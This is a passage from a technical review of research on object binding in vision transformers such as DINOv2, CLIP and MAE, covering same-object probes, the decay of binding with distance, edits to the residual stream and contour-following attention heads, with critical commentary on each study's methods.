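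where $W_1$ has $k$ rows and $d$ columns, $k$ is much smaller than $d$, and $S$ is a diagonal matrix of +1s and −1s. In other words, $W_1$ reduces each token to $k$ learned combinations of its dimensions, and the probe multiplies the two shortened tokens entry by entry and adds up the results. Where $S$ has a +1, agreement between the patches raises the score, and where it has a −1, agreement lowers it. This arrangement also guarantees that swapping the two patches leaves the score unchanged. Tokens in DINOv2-Large have 1,024 dimensions, so an unrestricted matrix would need about a million weights. With $k = 64$, for example, $W_1$ would need 65,536.

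Several combinations are also needed when an image contains more than two objects. No third number is as different from +1 and −1 as they are from each other, but in two dimensions three zebras can have codes pointing 120 degrees apart. The dot product is then 1 for patches on the same zebra and −0.5 for patches on different zebras.

Li and colleagues compared these pairwise probes with pointwise ones, which classify each patch before comparing it with another. A pointwise probe turns the tokens into two probability distributions and takes their inner product:

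$$p = \text{softmax}(W_c x + b), \qquad q = \text{softmax}(W_c y + b), \qquad \text{score} = \sum_{c} p(c)\,q(c).$$

In the class version, the distributions range over categories. If the probe gives each of two patches a 0.9 chance of being zebra and a 0.1 chance of being grass, the score is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, even if the patches lie on different zebras. The identity version has 100 output channels for individual objects. These channels have no fixed meanings, because "zebra 1" in one photograph is unrelated to "zebra 1" in the next. During training, a matching algorithm therefore finds the best-fitting assignment of objects to channels for each image.

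In DINOv2-Large, the low-rank quadratic probe beat all the others from the middle layers onward. The diagonal probe also clearly beat the linear one, although both learn one weight per dimension, so the improvement comes from multiplication rather than extra capacity. Li and colleagues take the low-rank probe's advantage over the diagonal one as a sign that the information is spread over many dimensions, but the low-rank probe also has many more weights, which could explain the advantage.

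They also conclude from the class probe's weaker score that the model encodes which individual object a patch belongs to, as well as its category. The comparison alone doesn't show this. A quadratic probe can also use any position information in the tokens, and nearby patches usually share an object. A class probe learns to ignore position except where it helps to predict the category. The quadratic probe could therefore score higher by combining category with proximity, even if the model doesn't encode individual objects.

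Attention also makes a quadratic comparison. *Objects as Addresses* points out that the score between a query and a key, $h_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K h_j$, has the same form as the probe, but its matrices are learned during the model's own training instead of from object labels. An attention head could therefore use same-object information in the form the probe detects.

### Scores by model and layer

Li and colleagues resized the images so that every model worked on the same grid of patches. Always answering "different" therefore gives the same baseline accuracy of 72.6 percent for every model, which leaves an error of 27.4 points. The table gives each model's best layer and the share of this error that the probe removed. For DINOv2-Large, the share is (90.2 − 72.6) / 27.4, or 64 percent.

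| Model | Best accuracy (%) | Error removed (%) | Depth of best layer (0 = first, 1 = last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2 | 64 | 0.78 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8 | 59 | 0.77 |
| DINOv2-Base | 87.5 | 54 | 0.82 |
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7 | 51 | 1.00 |
| Supervised, Large | 84.2 | 42 | 0.39 |
| CLIP, Large | 82.9 | 38 | 0.65 |
| MAE, Large | 76.3 | 14 | 0.13 |

An accuracy of 90.2 percent still allows many errors on same-object pairs, which are the pairs of most interest. A probe would get exactly this score if it classified every different-object pair correctly but only 64 percent of the same-object pairs. The real errors are presumably spread over both kinds of pair.

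Model size does not explain the ranking. The smallest DINOv2 model beats the large versions of the other three, and the giant DINOv2 model does slightly worse than the large one. But the models differ in training data as well as objective, so the table can't show that the objective alone explains the ranking.

Decoding rarely works best at the last layer. It works best at layer 18 of 24 in DINOv2-Large, before the middle in the supervised model, and near the start in MAE. Testing only the output tokens can therefore underestimate how well a network separates objects.

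### Two versions of the ranking

Li and colleagues posted their paper on 28 October 2025 and revised it on 21 January 2026. The two versions rank the models differently. The first reported clear binding in MAE and weak binding in supervised models. In the revision and the NeurIPS 2025 conference proceedings, MAE ranks last and the supervised model ranks above CLIP.

| Accuracy and depth of best layer | First version | Revised version |
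|---|---|---|
| 84.2%, depth 0.39 | CLIP | Supervised |
| 82.9%, depth 0.65 | MAE | CLIP |
| 76.3%, depth 0.13 | Supervised | MAE |

The numbers are unchanged and only the order of the names differs, which looks like a correction of mislabelled rows rather than a new experiment. The later order is the one to cite for the effect of training on binding.

The explanations changed along with the names. In the first version, Li and colleagues reasoned that MAE has to work out which object a missing patch belongs to in order to fill it in, and that training on ImageNet labels rewards recognising the main object but not grouping its patches. In the revision, they argue that category labels still provide useful signals about object identity. Both accounts sound plausible, but they didn't test either one separately. The same is true of their explanations that DINO must find what stays constant across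 crops of the same scene, and that captions give CLIP a name for each object that ties its patches together.

### Conflicting results for masked autoencoders

Other studies disagree about how weak MAE is. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, trained a similar probe on one layer of a large MAE model, using COCO, another collection of labelled photographs. MAE's AUC was 0.54, barely above chance, while CLIP's was 0.85. Singal reads this as confirming the low score on ADE20K.

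*I Walk the Line* found the opposite with the same quadratic probe on artificial images. Each image showed two identical blobs of one colour, 5 to 12 pixels apart, and the probe had to determine whether two patches lay on the same blob. MAE had the highest accuracy of the seven models, 99.0 percent, followed by DINOv2 with 98.7 percent. The two CLIP models and the original DINO scored about 91 percent. Always choosing the more common answer would have given 50.1 percent accuracy.

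MAE also does well on photographs in some tests. *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* (Geusen and Konukoglu, 2026) compared frozen models on pairs of patches from the same category in ADE20K. A base-size MAE trained only on COCO images had an AUC of 0.836, compared with 0.833 for DINOv2 and 0.871 for DINOv3. In the dot task of Adeli and colleagues, MAE outperformed DINO and every supervised model. *Objects as Addresses* compared attention heads on instances of one category, and the head it selected in MAE did about as well as the one in DINOv3.

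These results are hard to explain if MAE lacks object information. Singal's figure of 0.54 is also surprisingly low. Distance alone gave an AUC of 0.79 on the COCO pairs in *Objects as Addresses*, and MAE needs position information to fill in a patch's neighbours, so a probe that picked up only position should have scored higher than 0.54. The probe may not have fitted MAE's tokens properly, or the chosen layer may have been a bad one. The safest conclusion is that a quadratic probe has trouble reading same-object information from MAE's tokens on cluttered photographs, though the tokens may still contain it in a form that this probe can't easily read.

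### How binding falls with distance

A probe can do well by guessing that nearby patches belong to the same object, so Singal examined how the probe's output depends on the distance between patches. If the tokens encoded object identity faithfully, the probe should match a zebra's ear to its tail as reliably as to its cheek.

Singal mainly used the large versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3 and 2,000 images from ADE20K, with separate images for training and testing the probe. Singal gave each patch the label that covered most of its area. Unlike Li and colleagues, Singal trained on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, which removes the incentive to predict "different" by default.

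For the distance test, Singal took only pairs on the same object, sorted them by the size of the object, and averaged the probability of "same" that the probe assigned at each distance. These are the results for layer 6 of DINOv3, with sizes and distances in patches:

| Distance | Object size 8–16 | Size 16–32 | Size 32–64 | Size 64 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
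| 3–6 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 6–10 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10–15 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 15–22 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 22–32 | – | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The probability drops down every column but hardly changes along the rows, at least up to about 10 patches. Distance therefore matters much more than size. (The last value for objects of 16 to 32 patches goes up again, but few pairs are that far apart on an object of that size.)

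An exponential with a floor describes the curve well:

$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c.$$

Here $d$ is the distance, $a$ is the size of the part that fades, $c$ is the level at which the curve flattens out, and $\lambda$ is the distance over which the fading part shrinks to 37 percent of its value. On COCO, Singal fitted $\lambda \approx 5.5$ patches and $c \approx 0.43$ for DINOv3. With $a = 0.35$, which roughly matches the measured values, the formula gives 0.70 at a distance of 1.5 patches, 0.56 at 5.5 and 0.45 at 16.5. Singal calls this range the "spatial horizon" of binding, although the curve has no sharp cutoff.

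The decay appears with more than one type of probe. Besides a full quadratic probe, Singal used a weighted sum of products and a small two-layer network that received the products and absolute differences of the two tokens. Singal calls the weighted sum linear, but it is the diagonal probe of Li and colleagues. The next table shows how far the probability fell from pairs less than 4 patches apart to pairs more than 15 apart. Singal measured DINOv3 at an early layer and DINOv2 at a late one.

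| Probe | Drop in DINOv3 | Drop in DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full quadratic | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Weighted products | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Two-layer network | 0.44 | 0.36 |

The exponential fit explained at least 92 percent of the variation in all six cases, but the size of the drop depends on the probe. For DINOv3, it more than doubles from one probe to another. Singal therefore treats the existence of the decay, but not its steepness, as a finding about the representation.

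The decay with distance also appears outside ADE20K and the DINO family. On COCO, the probability for DINOv3 fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 beyond 15 patches. CLIP had a similar curve, with $\lambda \approx 7.6$ and $c \approx 0.42$. MAE had no usable signal, so it could not be tested for decay. Singal tested only one layer and one probe per model in this comparison.

Singal concedes that some decay with distance is expected, because image content changes gradually and neighbouring patches have similar tokens. More surprisingly, at some layers the probability of "same" stays substantial even for distant patches on the same object, which proximity can't explain.

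However, the curve contains only same-object pairs, so it doesn't show how the probe classifies two patches on different objects at the same distance. Suppose that, as distance grows, the predicted probability of "same" falls from 0.74 to 0.50 for same-object pairs and from 0.40 to 0.16 for different-object pairs. If the margin between them stayed at 0.34 at every distance, the probe would separate the two kinds of pair equally well throughout and would only have become less likely to answer "same". That would be reasonable for a probe with imperfect evidence, because patches that are far apart are less likely to share an object. An AUC computed separately at each distance would show whether the information itself fades.

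### Large objects and objects of the same category

The decay is visible in large objects, which contain more distant pairs. In Singal's test, the probe correctly linked 97.5 percent of same-object pairs in objects of 2 to 4 patches, but only 61.6 percent in objects of 64 patches or more. As the table above shows, most of this difference disappears when the distance between patches is held fixed.

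Dev and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern when they applied a probe trained on ADE20K to DINOv2 tokens from 500 COCO images, each containing at least five objects. Accuracy was 79.2 percent for small objects, 79.6 percent for medium ones and 71.1 percent for large ones.

The probe is also worse at telling apart objects of the same category, such as two zebras, than objects of different categories, such as a zebra and a giraffe. Singal measured how often it correctly classified two patches as belonging to different objects. This rate was 13.5 percentage points lower for same-category pairs in DINOv2 and 12.5 points lower in DINOv3, each at the layer with the largest effect.

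Objects of the same category are often close together and similar in size, and either could produce the gap. Singal controlled for each using stratified matching, sorting the pairs into bins by distance or size, comparing the two kinds of pair within each bin, and averaging the differences. The gap was 12.6 points after matching on distance and 13.1 after matching on size, so neither accounts for it.

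Singal then measured how much of the gap comes from similarity alone. A classifier that labels two tokens "same" when their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold had a gap of 4.8 points in DINOv2 and 6.0 in DINOv3, less than half the probe's gap. Singal concludes that the bias towards category is part of the binding signal and not just an overlap of features.

But the probe's training could also explain the difference. Its negative pairs came from any two objects in a scene, and many objects in a street or a kitchen belong to different categories. A probe can learn to reject such pairs by detecting differences in category, and it would then be worse at telling two zebras apart than an untrained similarity measure that puts no special weight on category. Training a second probe with negative pairs drawn only from objects of the same category would help to settle this. If the gap shrank a lot,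 the first probe had relied on category because of its training data rather than because the tokens contained nothing more useful.

On COCO, the gap was 10.5 points after matching on size and rose to 27.8 points for objects smaller than 24 patches. Singal argues that the probe links nearby patches strongly, so a bias towards category has the most effect at short range. Small objects of the same category may also be harder to tell apart, such as people in the background of a crowded photograph.

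### Parts and occlusion

ADE20K also labels parts of objects, such as the handle of a mug. Singal paired patches on a part with patches on the object it belongs to. The probe classified these pairs as the same object as often as it did pairs within the whole object, and far more often than pairs from unrelated objects. The tokens therefore don't seem to represent a handle as a separate object.

This is weak evidence about how the network itself divides up a scene. The probe was trained on outlines of whole objects, in which a handle and its mug count as one instance, so training favored ignoring the boundary between them. Proximity may also affect the result, since a part lies next to the rest of its object and Singal matched on distance and size in other tests but not in this one. A probe trained on part labels might find the boundary in the same tokens.

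Occlusion made almost no difference to binding once objects were matched on size. The gap between objects that ADE20K marks as partly hidden and fully visible ones was then 0.3 points in DINOv3 and −1.3 in DINOv2. Without matching, the partly hidden objects seemed to bind better by about 8 to 10 points. Singal attributes this gap to occluded objects being larger and more central in this dataset.

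That explanation doesn't fit well with the other results. Suppose the probe links 90 percent of pairs on small objects and 60 percent on large ones, whether or not the objects are partly hidden. If 80 percent of fully visible objects are small but only 40 percent of occluded ones are, the averages are 84 percent for fully visible objects and 72 percent for occluded ones. Larger size should make occluded objects look worse, but Singal found that they looked better. The occlusion test may have used a different score or a different mix of pairs. Until that is clear, the matched result is a reason to doubt the apparent benefit of occlusion, but it is weak evidence of how well these models join the visible pieces of an object behind a lamp post.

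### Object identity or local coherence

Li and colleagues interpret their probe's success as evidence that vision transformers represent which patches form an object. Singal interprets the signal more modestly, as a local part that links nearby patches and a weaker part that links patches of the same category at any distance.

The two accounts predict the same result for most randomly chosen pairs of patches, but they differ in a case such as two zebras standing nose to tail. The left zebra's head and rump may be 12 patches apart, while its rump is only 2 patches from the right zebra's nose. The head and rump should score higher if the tokens encode identity, but the rump and nose should score higher if only proximity and category matter, because both pairs are "zebra" and the second is closer.

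Some evidence suggests that the probe detects object identity rather than just proximity or category. Li and colleagues show photographs in which the probe, at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, distinguishes overlapping deer and links separate visible regions of the same deer. Proximity and category should not be enough to tell overlapping animals of one species apart. However, these are selected examples, and they give no score for such cases.

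*I Walk the Line* provides a more controlled comparison by using images of two identical blobs, which neither category nor appearance can separate. It also tests two scrambled versions of the images, one in which each patch is rotated in place and one in which a blob's patches are shuffled among the positions it occupied. On the easier version, DINOv2's accuracy fell from 98.7 to 87.2 percent for blobs and from 97.3 to 80.7 percent for thin curves. The continuity of an outline evidently contributes to the score beyond what the distance between patches provides.

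After scrambling removed the outlines, the probe still kept roughly three quarters of its margin over chance (about 50 percent) on blobs. Scrambling left mainly the arrangement of the patches in two clusters, so the result supports Singal's view that location accounts for much of the score. The drop may even overstate the role of continuity, since the probe had trained only on intact shapes.

Singal's category component has less support than the local one. The floor of the distance curve comes from pairs of patches on the same object, which always share a category, so the curve can't show whether the floor reflects category or identity. Singal links the floor to category because it and the same-category gap tend to be large in the same layers, a pattern Singal calls suggestive. The comparison covers four layers per model. In DINOv3, both were largest at the earliest of the four, about a quarter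 of the way through the network. In DINOv2, the floor was also largest there and fell to nearly zero by the last layer, but the gap peaked halfway through.

A gap of 12 or 13 points also does not mean that the probe groups patches by category instead of by instance. A probe with no information about individuals or position would accept two patches on different zebras as often as two patches on the same zebra. A moderate gap is compatible with rejecting most pairs on different individuals of one category, as in the example with 77 percent. A more informative test compares same-instance and different-instance pairs from one category at equal distances. *Objects as Addresses* made this comparison and found that some attention heads distinguish individuals, while the cosine similarity of whole tokens does so only weakly. The study did not train a probe on the tokens, so it does not show how much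 instance information a quadratic probe would find in them under the same controls.

Proximity and category probably explain much of the 90.2 percent score that Li and colleagues report, but probably not all of it, given the results on identical blobs and matched pairs. How much each contributes is unknown, partly because Li and colleagues tested their probe only on ADE20K and didn't break the result down by distance or category.

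The cause of the decay is also unknown. It could come from the position embeddings, from attention that favours nearby patches, or from the typical sizes of objects in the training images, and Singal's measurements don't distinguish between these. One could disturb the position information inside the network and see whether $\lambda$ changes, but Singal has not done this. Singal also measured distance in a straight line, which cuts across the gap in a horseshoe or a bent arm instead of following the object.

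## Where the binding signal sits in the residual stream and what it does

A same-object probe returns a single number for two patches but doesn't identify which part of each token produced it. Li and colleagues tried to isolate that part so they could follow it through DINOv2's layers and edit it.

### Splitting a token in two

They assume that a patch token at any layer is the sum of two vectors:

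$$h = f + b.$$

The feature part $f$ describes the patch in its context, including its texture and shape, but not which other patches it belongs with. The binding part $b$ contains that information. The idea comes from research on language models by Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt, who found that an added vector links a name to the facts about that person.

The equation alone doesn't determine the two parts, because moving any vector from $f$ to $b$ leaves the sum unchanged. Li and colleagues therefore start with a special case: two identical objects, A and B, in one image. They take a patch on A and the matching patch on B and subtract one token from the other:

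$$h_A - h_B = (f_A - f_B) + (b_A - b_B) \approx b_A - b_B.$$

The feature parts cancel only if they are nearly equal. Li and colleagues argue that they are, because the patches look the same, have almost the same context, and "any positional difference can be offloaded into the binding component". That last step assigns position to $b$ by definition, so the subtraction can't show whether $b$ contains anything else.

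They also prove that position must be involved in binding. Without position embeddings, two identical patches would enter the first layer as the same vector and have the same query. They would then have the same attention weights over all tokens and receive the same weighted average of values. The MLP turns equal inputs into equal outputs, so the two tokens would stay identical at every layer. Matching patches in two copies of a car would have identical tokens even if one car stood beside a boat and the other beside a tree, because the tokens would not record which patches are neighbours.

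Any difference between the copies must therefore start with position, but a network could use position to work out which patches are connected and then give all the patches of one car a common label. That label would not contain the location of each patch.

Photographs rarely contain identical patches, so for them Li and colleagues use their trained probe to find the binding part. They multiply the token by the probe's matrix, $b = Wh$. The result is truly part of the token only if $W$ leaves the token's components along the binding directions unchanged and removes all others, which training doesn't guarantee. If $W$ tripled the component along one direction, for example, subtracting $b$ would reverse and double that component instead of removing it.

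### Four identical cars

To test whether copies of one object have distinct binding parts, Li and colleagues used four identical pictures of a red car, A to D, each aligned with the patch grid in the same way. They subtracted the tokens of car A from the matching tokens of B, C and D, then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the differences varied most. Plotted along the first three directions, the differences formed three clusters, one each for B, C and D, that flat boundaries could separate. They conclude that the binding signal occupies only a few dimensions and that each copy has its own code.

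Position alone could produce the same picture. Suppose that tokens contained only the appearance of the patch and a code that changes steadily with its column $x$ and row $y$:

$$h = \text{appearance} + x\,u + y\,v,$$

where $u$ and $v$ are fixed vectors. Let car B stand 20 columns to the right of A, C 20 rows below A, and D 20 columns to the right and 20 rows below. A wheel at column 5 and row 7 in A is then at column 25 and row 7 in B, and subtracting the two tokens leaves $20u$. Subtracting the doors or the roofs also leaves $20u$, because every patch of B lies exactly 20 columns from its partner. The differences for C all equal $20v$, and those for D equal $20u + 20v$. That makes three perfectly tight clusters in only two dimensions, without any code for objects.

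Real position codes are less regular, but the one in DINOv2 comes close to this example in late layers. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) used linear decoders to read each token's position in the base-size model, and found that the directions carrying position spanned many dimensions in early layers but shrank to a plane by the final ones. The fixed pattern that Lin and colleagues found in the same model's keys is also strong, with 8 percent of the directions holding 53 percent of the variance on photographs. Identical patches in two places can therefore have quite different keys, though this result covers only the last layer's keys, not the whole token.

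Position could easily be the strongest component in the car experiment, even though it matched roughly the third to fifth principal components of an image's tokens in *Into the Rabbit Hull*. Appearance dominates those tokens, and the car experiment subtracts it.

One could settle much of this by shuffling the pieces of the car in the same way in all four copies, so that they no longer form a car, and repeating the subtraction. If the clusters stayed just as clean, location would be enough to explain them. Li and colleagues report no such control. Their clusters show that the tokens of identical cars differ systematically, which is object separation in a weak sense, but not whether the tokens encode "the same car" or only "the same part of the image".

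Other results are mixed. On ADE20K, a single threshold on patch distance was 77.2 percent accurate, compared with 90.2 percent for the quadratic probe. (The paper calls this "patch embedding distance" but presents it as a baseline for dataset statistics, so it probably means distance in the image.) The probe must therefore use more than proximity, but much of the rest could be category information. When *Objects as Addresses* controlled for both category and relative position, the cosine similarity of whole tokens reached an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.63 across eight models. If the tokens do encode individual objects by more than position, that information is probably a small part of each token.

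### From surface to object to category

Li and colleagues followed the signal through the 24 layers of DINOv2-Large using an image designed to make binding difficult, with two identical red cars, a red car of another brand, and a red boat. In the early layers, the probe grouped patches with similar surfaces, so parts of a car could match the boat's hull. In the middle layers, it increasingly grouped patches by the object they belonged to. Towards the top, it treated all the red cars as one object.

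In a simpler image with two identical cars and a boat, pairs of patches on the same car scored around 0.5 in early layers and moved towards 1 with depth, although some stayed near 0 even in deep layers. Pairs with one patch on each car scored near 0 before layer 12. Their scores then rose, and by the last layer many were close to 1, meaning the probe often classified patches from different cars as the same object.

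To explain this, Li and colleagues suggest that the network needs positional information to distinguish patches that look alike, and later drops it to make room for information about categories. They trained linear probes to read the coordinates of each patch, and the error rose markedly at layer 21. The timing fits their explanation only loosely. The cars began to merge around the middle of the network, well before that jump, so a sudden loss of positional information can't have started the merging.

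The late merging might also come from the probe. Each layer has its own probe, trained on pairs that encourage it to use category. If category becomes easier to read with depth, a late probe will rely on it more, even if the tokens still distinguish the two cars in some other way. *Objects as Addresses* found that some attention heads at layer 10 of 12 in the base-size DINOv2 and DINOv3 still distinguish pixel-identical copies.

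Singal's results on photographs are harder to reconcile with a general shift towards category in the top layers, because such a shift should make the probe's accuracy gap between different-category and same-category pairs largest there.

| Depth (0 = first layer, 1 = last) | Gap in DINOv2 (points) | Gap in DINOv3 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 6.7 | 12.5 |
| 0.52 | 13.5 | 6.4 |
| 0.78 | 6.8 | 5.0 |
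| 1.00 | 4.0 | 5.6 |

In DINOv2 the gap was smallest at the last layer. Singal describes DINOv2 as changing from a semantic regime to a geometric one, the reverse of the order that Li and colleagues propose. The two tests differ, since most objects of one category in a photograph are not identical, and exact copies may merge when ordinary cars do not. Still, the evidence that the model comes to distinguish individual objects and then loses the distinction comes from pictures of a few red cars, and I expect the pattern to be less clear in photographs.

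The claim that position fades also needs a qualification. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, linear decoders identified a token's exact grid cell almost perfectly up to layer 8 of 12, after which accuracy collapsed. *What DINO saw* (Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues, 2026) measured approximate position instead, by fitting a linear probe to about 2.5 percent of an image's patches and testing it on the rest. Its main test set was 100 microscope images of materials, which have no preferred direction, so the probe couldn't rely on cues such as sky at the top. The paper reports $R^2$, the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe explains.

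| Model | $R^2$ for position in the output tokens |
|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.97 |
| DINOv2, small | 0.86 |
| MAE, base | 0.79 |
| DINOv2, base | 0.76 |
| DINO, base | 0.71 |
| CLIP, base | 0.12 |
| Supervised on ImageNet, base | 0.07 |

In DINOv2, $R^2$ stayed roughly constant across layers. The two findings are compatible. On a grid 37 patches wide, the coordinates have a variance of 114, so an $R^2$ of 0.8 leaves a mean squared error of about 23, or a typical error of 4.8 patches. This is too imprecise to identify a token's cell but precise enough to distinguish two cars 15 patches apart. In DINOv3, individual dimensions of the tokens became more positional with depth, which Pawlowsky and colleagues attribute to its rotary encoding. This encoding adds position information at every layer, whereas DINOv2 adds its position embedding only at the start.

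The output tokens of CLIP and the supervised model contain almost no position information that a linear probe can read, yet the same-object accuracy that Li and colleagues measured in the large versions of these models changed little across layers. Linearly readable position therefore doesn't seem necessary for a good score on ADE20K. It may still be necessary for telling identical copies apart, which Li and colleagues tested only on DINOv2.

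### Editing the binding part at layer 18

The evidence so far concerns what researchers can read from the tokens. To test whether the network uses the binding signal, Li and colleagues edited it in two ways at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large.

One edit was to shuffle the binding parts among an image's patches while the rest of each token stayed in place. The other used the true outlines of objects to pull each binding part towards the mean for its object:

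$$\tilde b_i = (1-\alpha)\,\bar b_{\text{object}} + \alpha\, b_i.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ nothing changes, and at $\alpha = 0$ every patch of an object has the same binding part. If three patches on a zebra had values of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 in one dimension, $\alpha = 0.5$ would turn them into 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1.

For each condition, Li and colleagues trained new linear classifiers on the final layer, using part of ADE20K. One performed semantic segmentation, which labels the category at each location, and another performed instance segmentation, which also separates individual objects. They scored both by mIoU, the mean overlap (IoU) between predicted and true regions, and also computed the DINO loss, which measures how much the model's summaries of different crops of an image differ.

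| Binding part at layer 18 | Semantic mIoU (%) | Instance mIoU (%) | DINO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 44.14 | 35.14 | 0.618 |
| Shuffled, ratio 0.5 | 41.03 | 31.39 | 0.659 |
| Shuffled, ratio 1 | 39.20 | 28.19 | 0.675 |
| Halfway to the object's mean | 44.91 | 36.37 | – |
| Replaced by the object's mean | 43.59 | 37.02 | – |

Full shuffling reduced the semantic score by about 11 percent and the instance score by 20 percent. The larger drop in the instance score is consistent with $b$ helping to distinguish individuals. Each condition used new classifiers, which could adapt to the edited tokens, so the drop probably reflects lost information and not just unfamiliar input.

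The DINO loss provides less clear evidence on this point. Li and colleagues didn't retrain the network for that test, so its last six layers had never received tokens made from two different patches, and almost any such mixture might raise the loss. They also left out DINOv2's patch objective, which would have been useful here because it depends directly on the shuffled tokens.

The experiment lacks a comparison with shuffling an equally large but different part of the token. The binding part probably includes position and category as well as object identity, and losing position or category would also harm segmentation. Shuffling $b$ only among patches of the same object would test the role of position. This would scramble position but preserve object identity, so a drop as large as the original one would suggest that position was responsible.

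Injecting the object's mean raised the instance score by less than two points, even though the edit used the correct outlines. The edit makes patches within an object more alike but doesn't push different objects apart, so two zebras with nearly the same average binding part stay nearly the same. The semantic score improved at the halfway point but ended slightly below its starting value, perhaps because full averaging erases useful differences between the parts of an object. The gains also depend on information from human labels, so they show that later layers can pass on a cleaner signal, not that the model produces one.

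Li and colleagues concede that the split between $f$ and $b$ is a simplification and that they have not shown a causal link between the binding signal and performance. They tested only segmentation, so it is unknown whether the signal helps with other tasks, such as answering questions about a scene. The shuffling result makes it likely that the network uses some information in these directions, but it is much less certain that this information is object identity.

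### A weak link to attention

Attention is one place where the network could use the binding signal. Li and colleagues correlated the probe's scores at one layer with the attention weights at the next, using the image with two identical cars and a boat. The correlations in two middle layers were 0.163 and 0.201, both with $p < 0.001$ in a permutation test, which compares the result with randomly reassigned pairs.

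These correlations are reliable for that image but small. A linear relationship with the probe's score accounts for only about 3 to 4 percent of the variation in attention (the square of the correlation). Li and colleagues expected a modest value because attention has many functions besides binding. They found almost no correlation in early layers. In deeper layers, some background patches received a lot of attention despite low same-object scores, possibly because the network uses them to store global information, as Darcet and colleagues described.

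Li and colleagues take the correlation to mean that the model uses the signal when it allocates attention. The correlation could equally arise because neighbouring or similar patches score high on both measures. In another comparison, the quadratic probe did better than a version that replaced its learned matrix with the next layer's query and key matrices. But the printed formula for that version has a minus sign, so a higher query-key score gives a lower probability of "same object". The minus sign may be a misprint, but if they did compute it that way, we can learn little about attention from the comparison.

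### Heads that follow contours

None of this explains how the signal gets into the tokens. In *I Walk the Line*, Alexa Tartaglini and Michael Lepori looked for one possible source, attention heads that respond when a contour continues from one patch into the next. Gestalt psychologists proposed in the early twentieth century that people use such continuity to group what they see.

Each blob is a single-colour shape bounded by a smooth closed curve through points placed around a centre at slightly irregular angles and random distances. In the binding test with two identical shapes, scrambling the patches lowered probe accuracy in all seven models, by 6 to 12 points for blobs and 9 to 17 for thin curves.

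To find the responsible heads, Tartaglini and Lepori used images with a single blob. They chose a patch on its edge and slid the contents out of line with the neighbouring patches by $t$ pixels, so that at $t = 0$ the outline was continuous. At each step they recorded the largest attention weight from the neighbouring edge patches to the chosen one, and then averaged over all the edge patches. They repeated the measurement with the contents of the chosen patch turned by 90 or 270 degrees, which keeps the same pixels but breaks the contour. The ratio of the two is the continuity sensitivity index:

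$$S(t) = \max\left(1,\ \frac{a_{\text{original}}(t)}{a_{\text{rotated}}(t)}\right).$$

The index is the ratio of a head's attention weight on the chosen patch when the contour is continuous to its weight when the contour is broken, so weights of 0.16 and 0.02 give an index of 8. For a head that responds to continuity, the index should peak at $t = 0$ and fall as the patch moves out of line. Head 10 in layer 1 of a CLIP model is one such head. Weights of 0.0016 and 0.0002 also give an index of 8, but a head with weights that small would move very little information between the patches.

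Heads with a high index were mostly in the first four layers. In two untrained networks, the index was 1 everywhere except in the first layer, where random weights can respond to the pixels. The sensitivity of heads in later layers must therefore come from training. These heads are also in roughly the same layers where binding becomes readable. In DINOv2 and MAE, contour heads appear up to layers 4 and 5, and probe accuracy rises around those layers. In the supervised models, both the heads and the best probe scores are concentrated around layers 1 and 2.

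Tartaglini and Lepori then checked whether the same heads stood out on other images. For each model, they compared the index values of all 144 heads at $t = 0$ on blobs, curves and photographs of ImageNet objects. The average correlation across models and pairs of datasets was 0.664. A few heads with very high values can dominate such a correlation, but those are the heads of interest. The agreement with photographs matters most, because we would learn little about ordinary vision from a head that responded only to flat coloured shapes.

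Finally, for each layer they probed, Tartaglini and Lepori disabled the five heads with the highest index in the preceding layers. They replaced the heads' outputs with an average, which removes whatever varies from image to image. If these heads supply information about contours, probe accuracy should fall more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones. The selectivity of the edit is the difference between the two drops. For example, a drop of 6 points on intact blobs and 2 on scrambled ones gives a selectivity of 4.

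For comparison, they disabled 20 random sets of five heads per layer, each with the same number of heads from each preceding layer as the contour set. Disabling the contour heads was typically more selective than disabling random ones "at least for 1 layer per model". They plot the middle half of the random results, and a set of heads with no special role would land above that range a quarter of the time. If the 11 layers were independent, this would happen in at least one layer about 96 percent of the time ($1 - 0.75^{11}$). Neighbouring layers aren't independent, so the real figure is lower, but one favourable layer is still weak evidence.

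Many models have more than five heads that seem to follow contours, so some random sets probably included a few, which may also have hidden part of the effect. Tartaglini and Lepori call their ablation results "positive, but somewhat preliminary", which seems right. The existence of contour heads is well supported, but their contribution to binding is plausible and not yet established. Heads that connect neighbouring edge patches could also help explain why Singal's binding signal weakens with distance, since information would have to travel along an outline in several steps.

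Arnold and Gröbner (2026) used a cleaner intervention to study another grouping cue, convexity, in *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*. They tested BEiT, a model that learns to fill in masked patches by choosing from a fixed set of visual codes. They generated 10,000 images of darts, which are four-sided shapes with a notch, and masked the notch. BEiT usually filled in the notch to complete a triangle, which matches the human tendency to see convex regions as objects.

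Every head adds its output to the residual stream, so Arnold and Gröbner could calculate how far each one moved the prediction towards a filled or an empty notch. One head in the first layer had a small but consistent effect towards filling it. When they scaled this head's output to 0.3 of its normal size, the predictions shifted towards an empty notch, as expected. Unlike the contour study, this experiment measured the model's own output rather than a probe's accuracy. However, it tested which side of an edge the model treats as part of the object, and the darts appeared one at a time, so it doesn't show whether early heads also help to keep two objects apart.

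## Attention heads that keep two objects of the same kind apart

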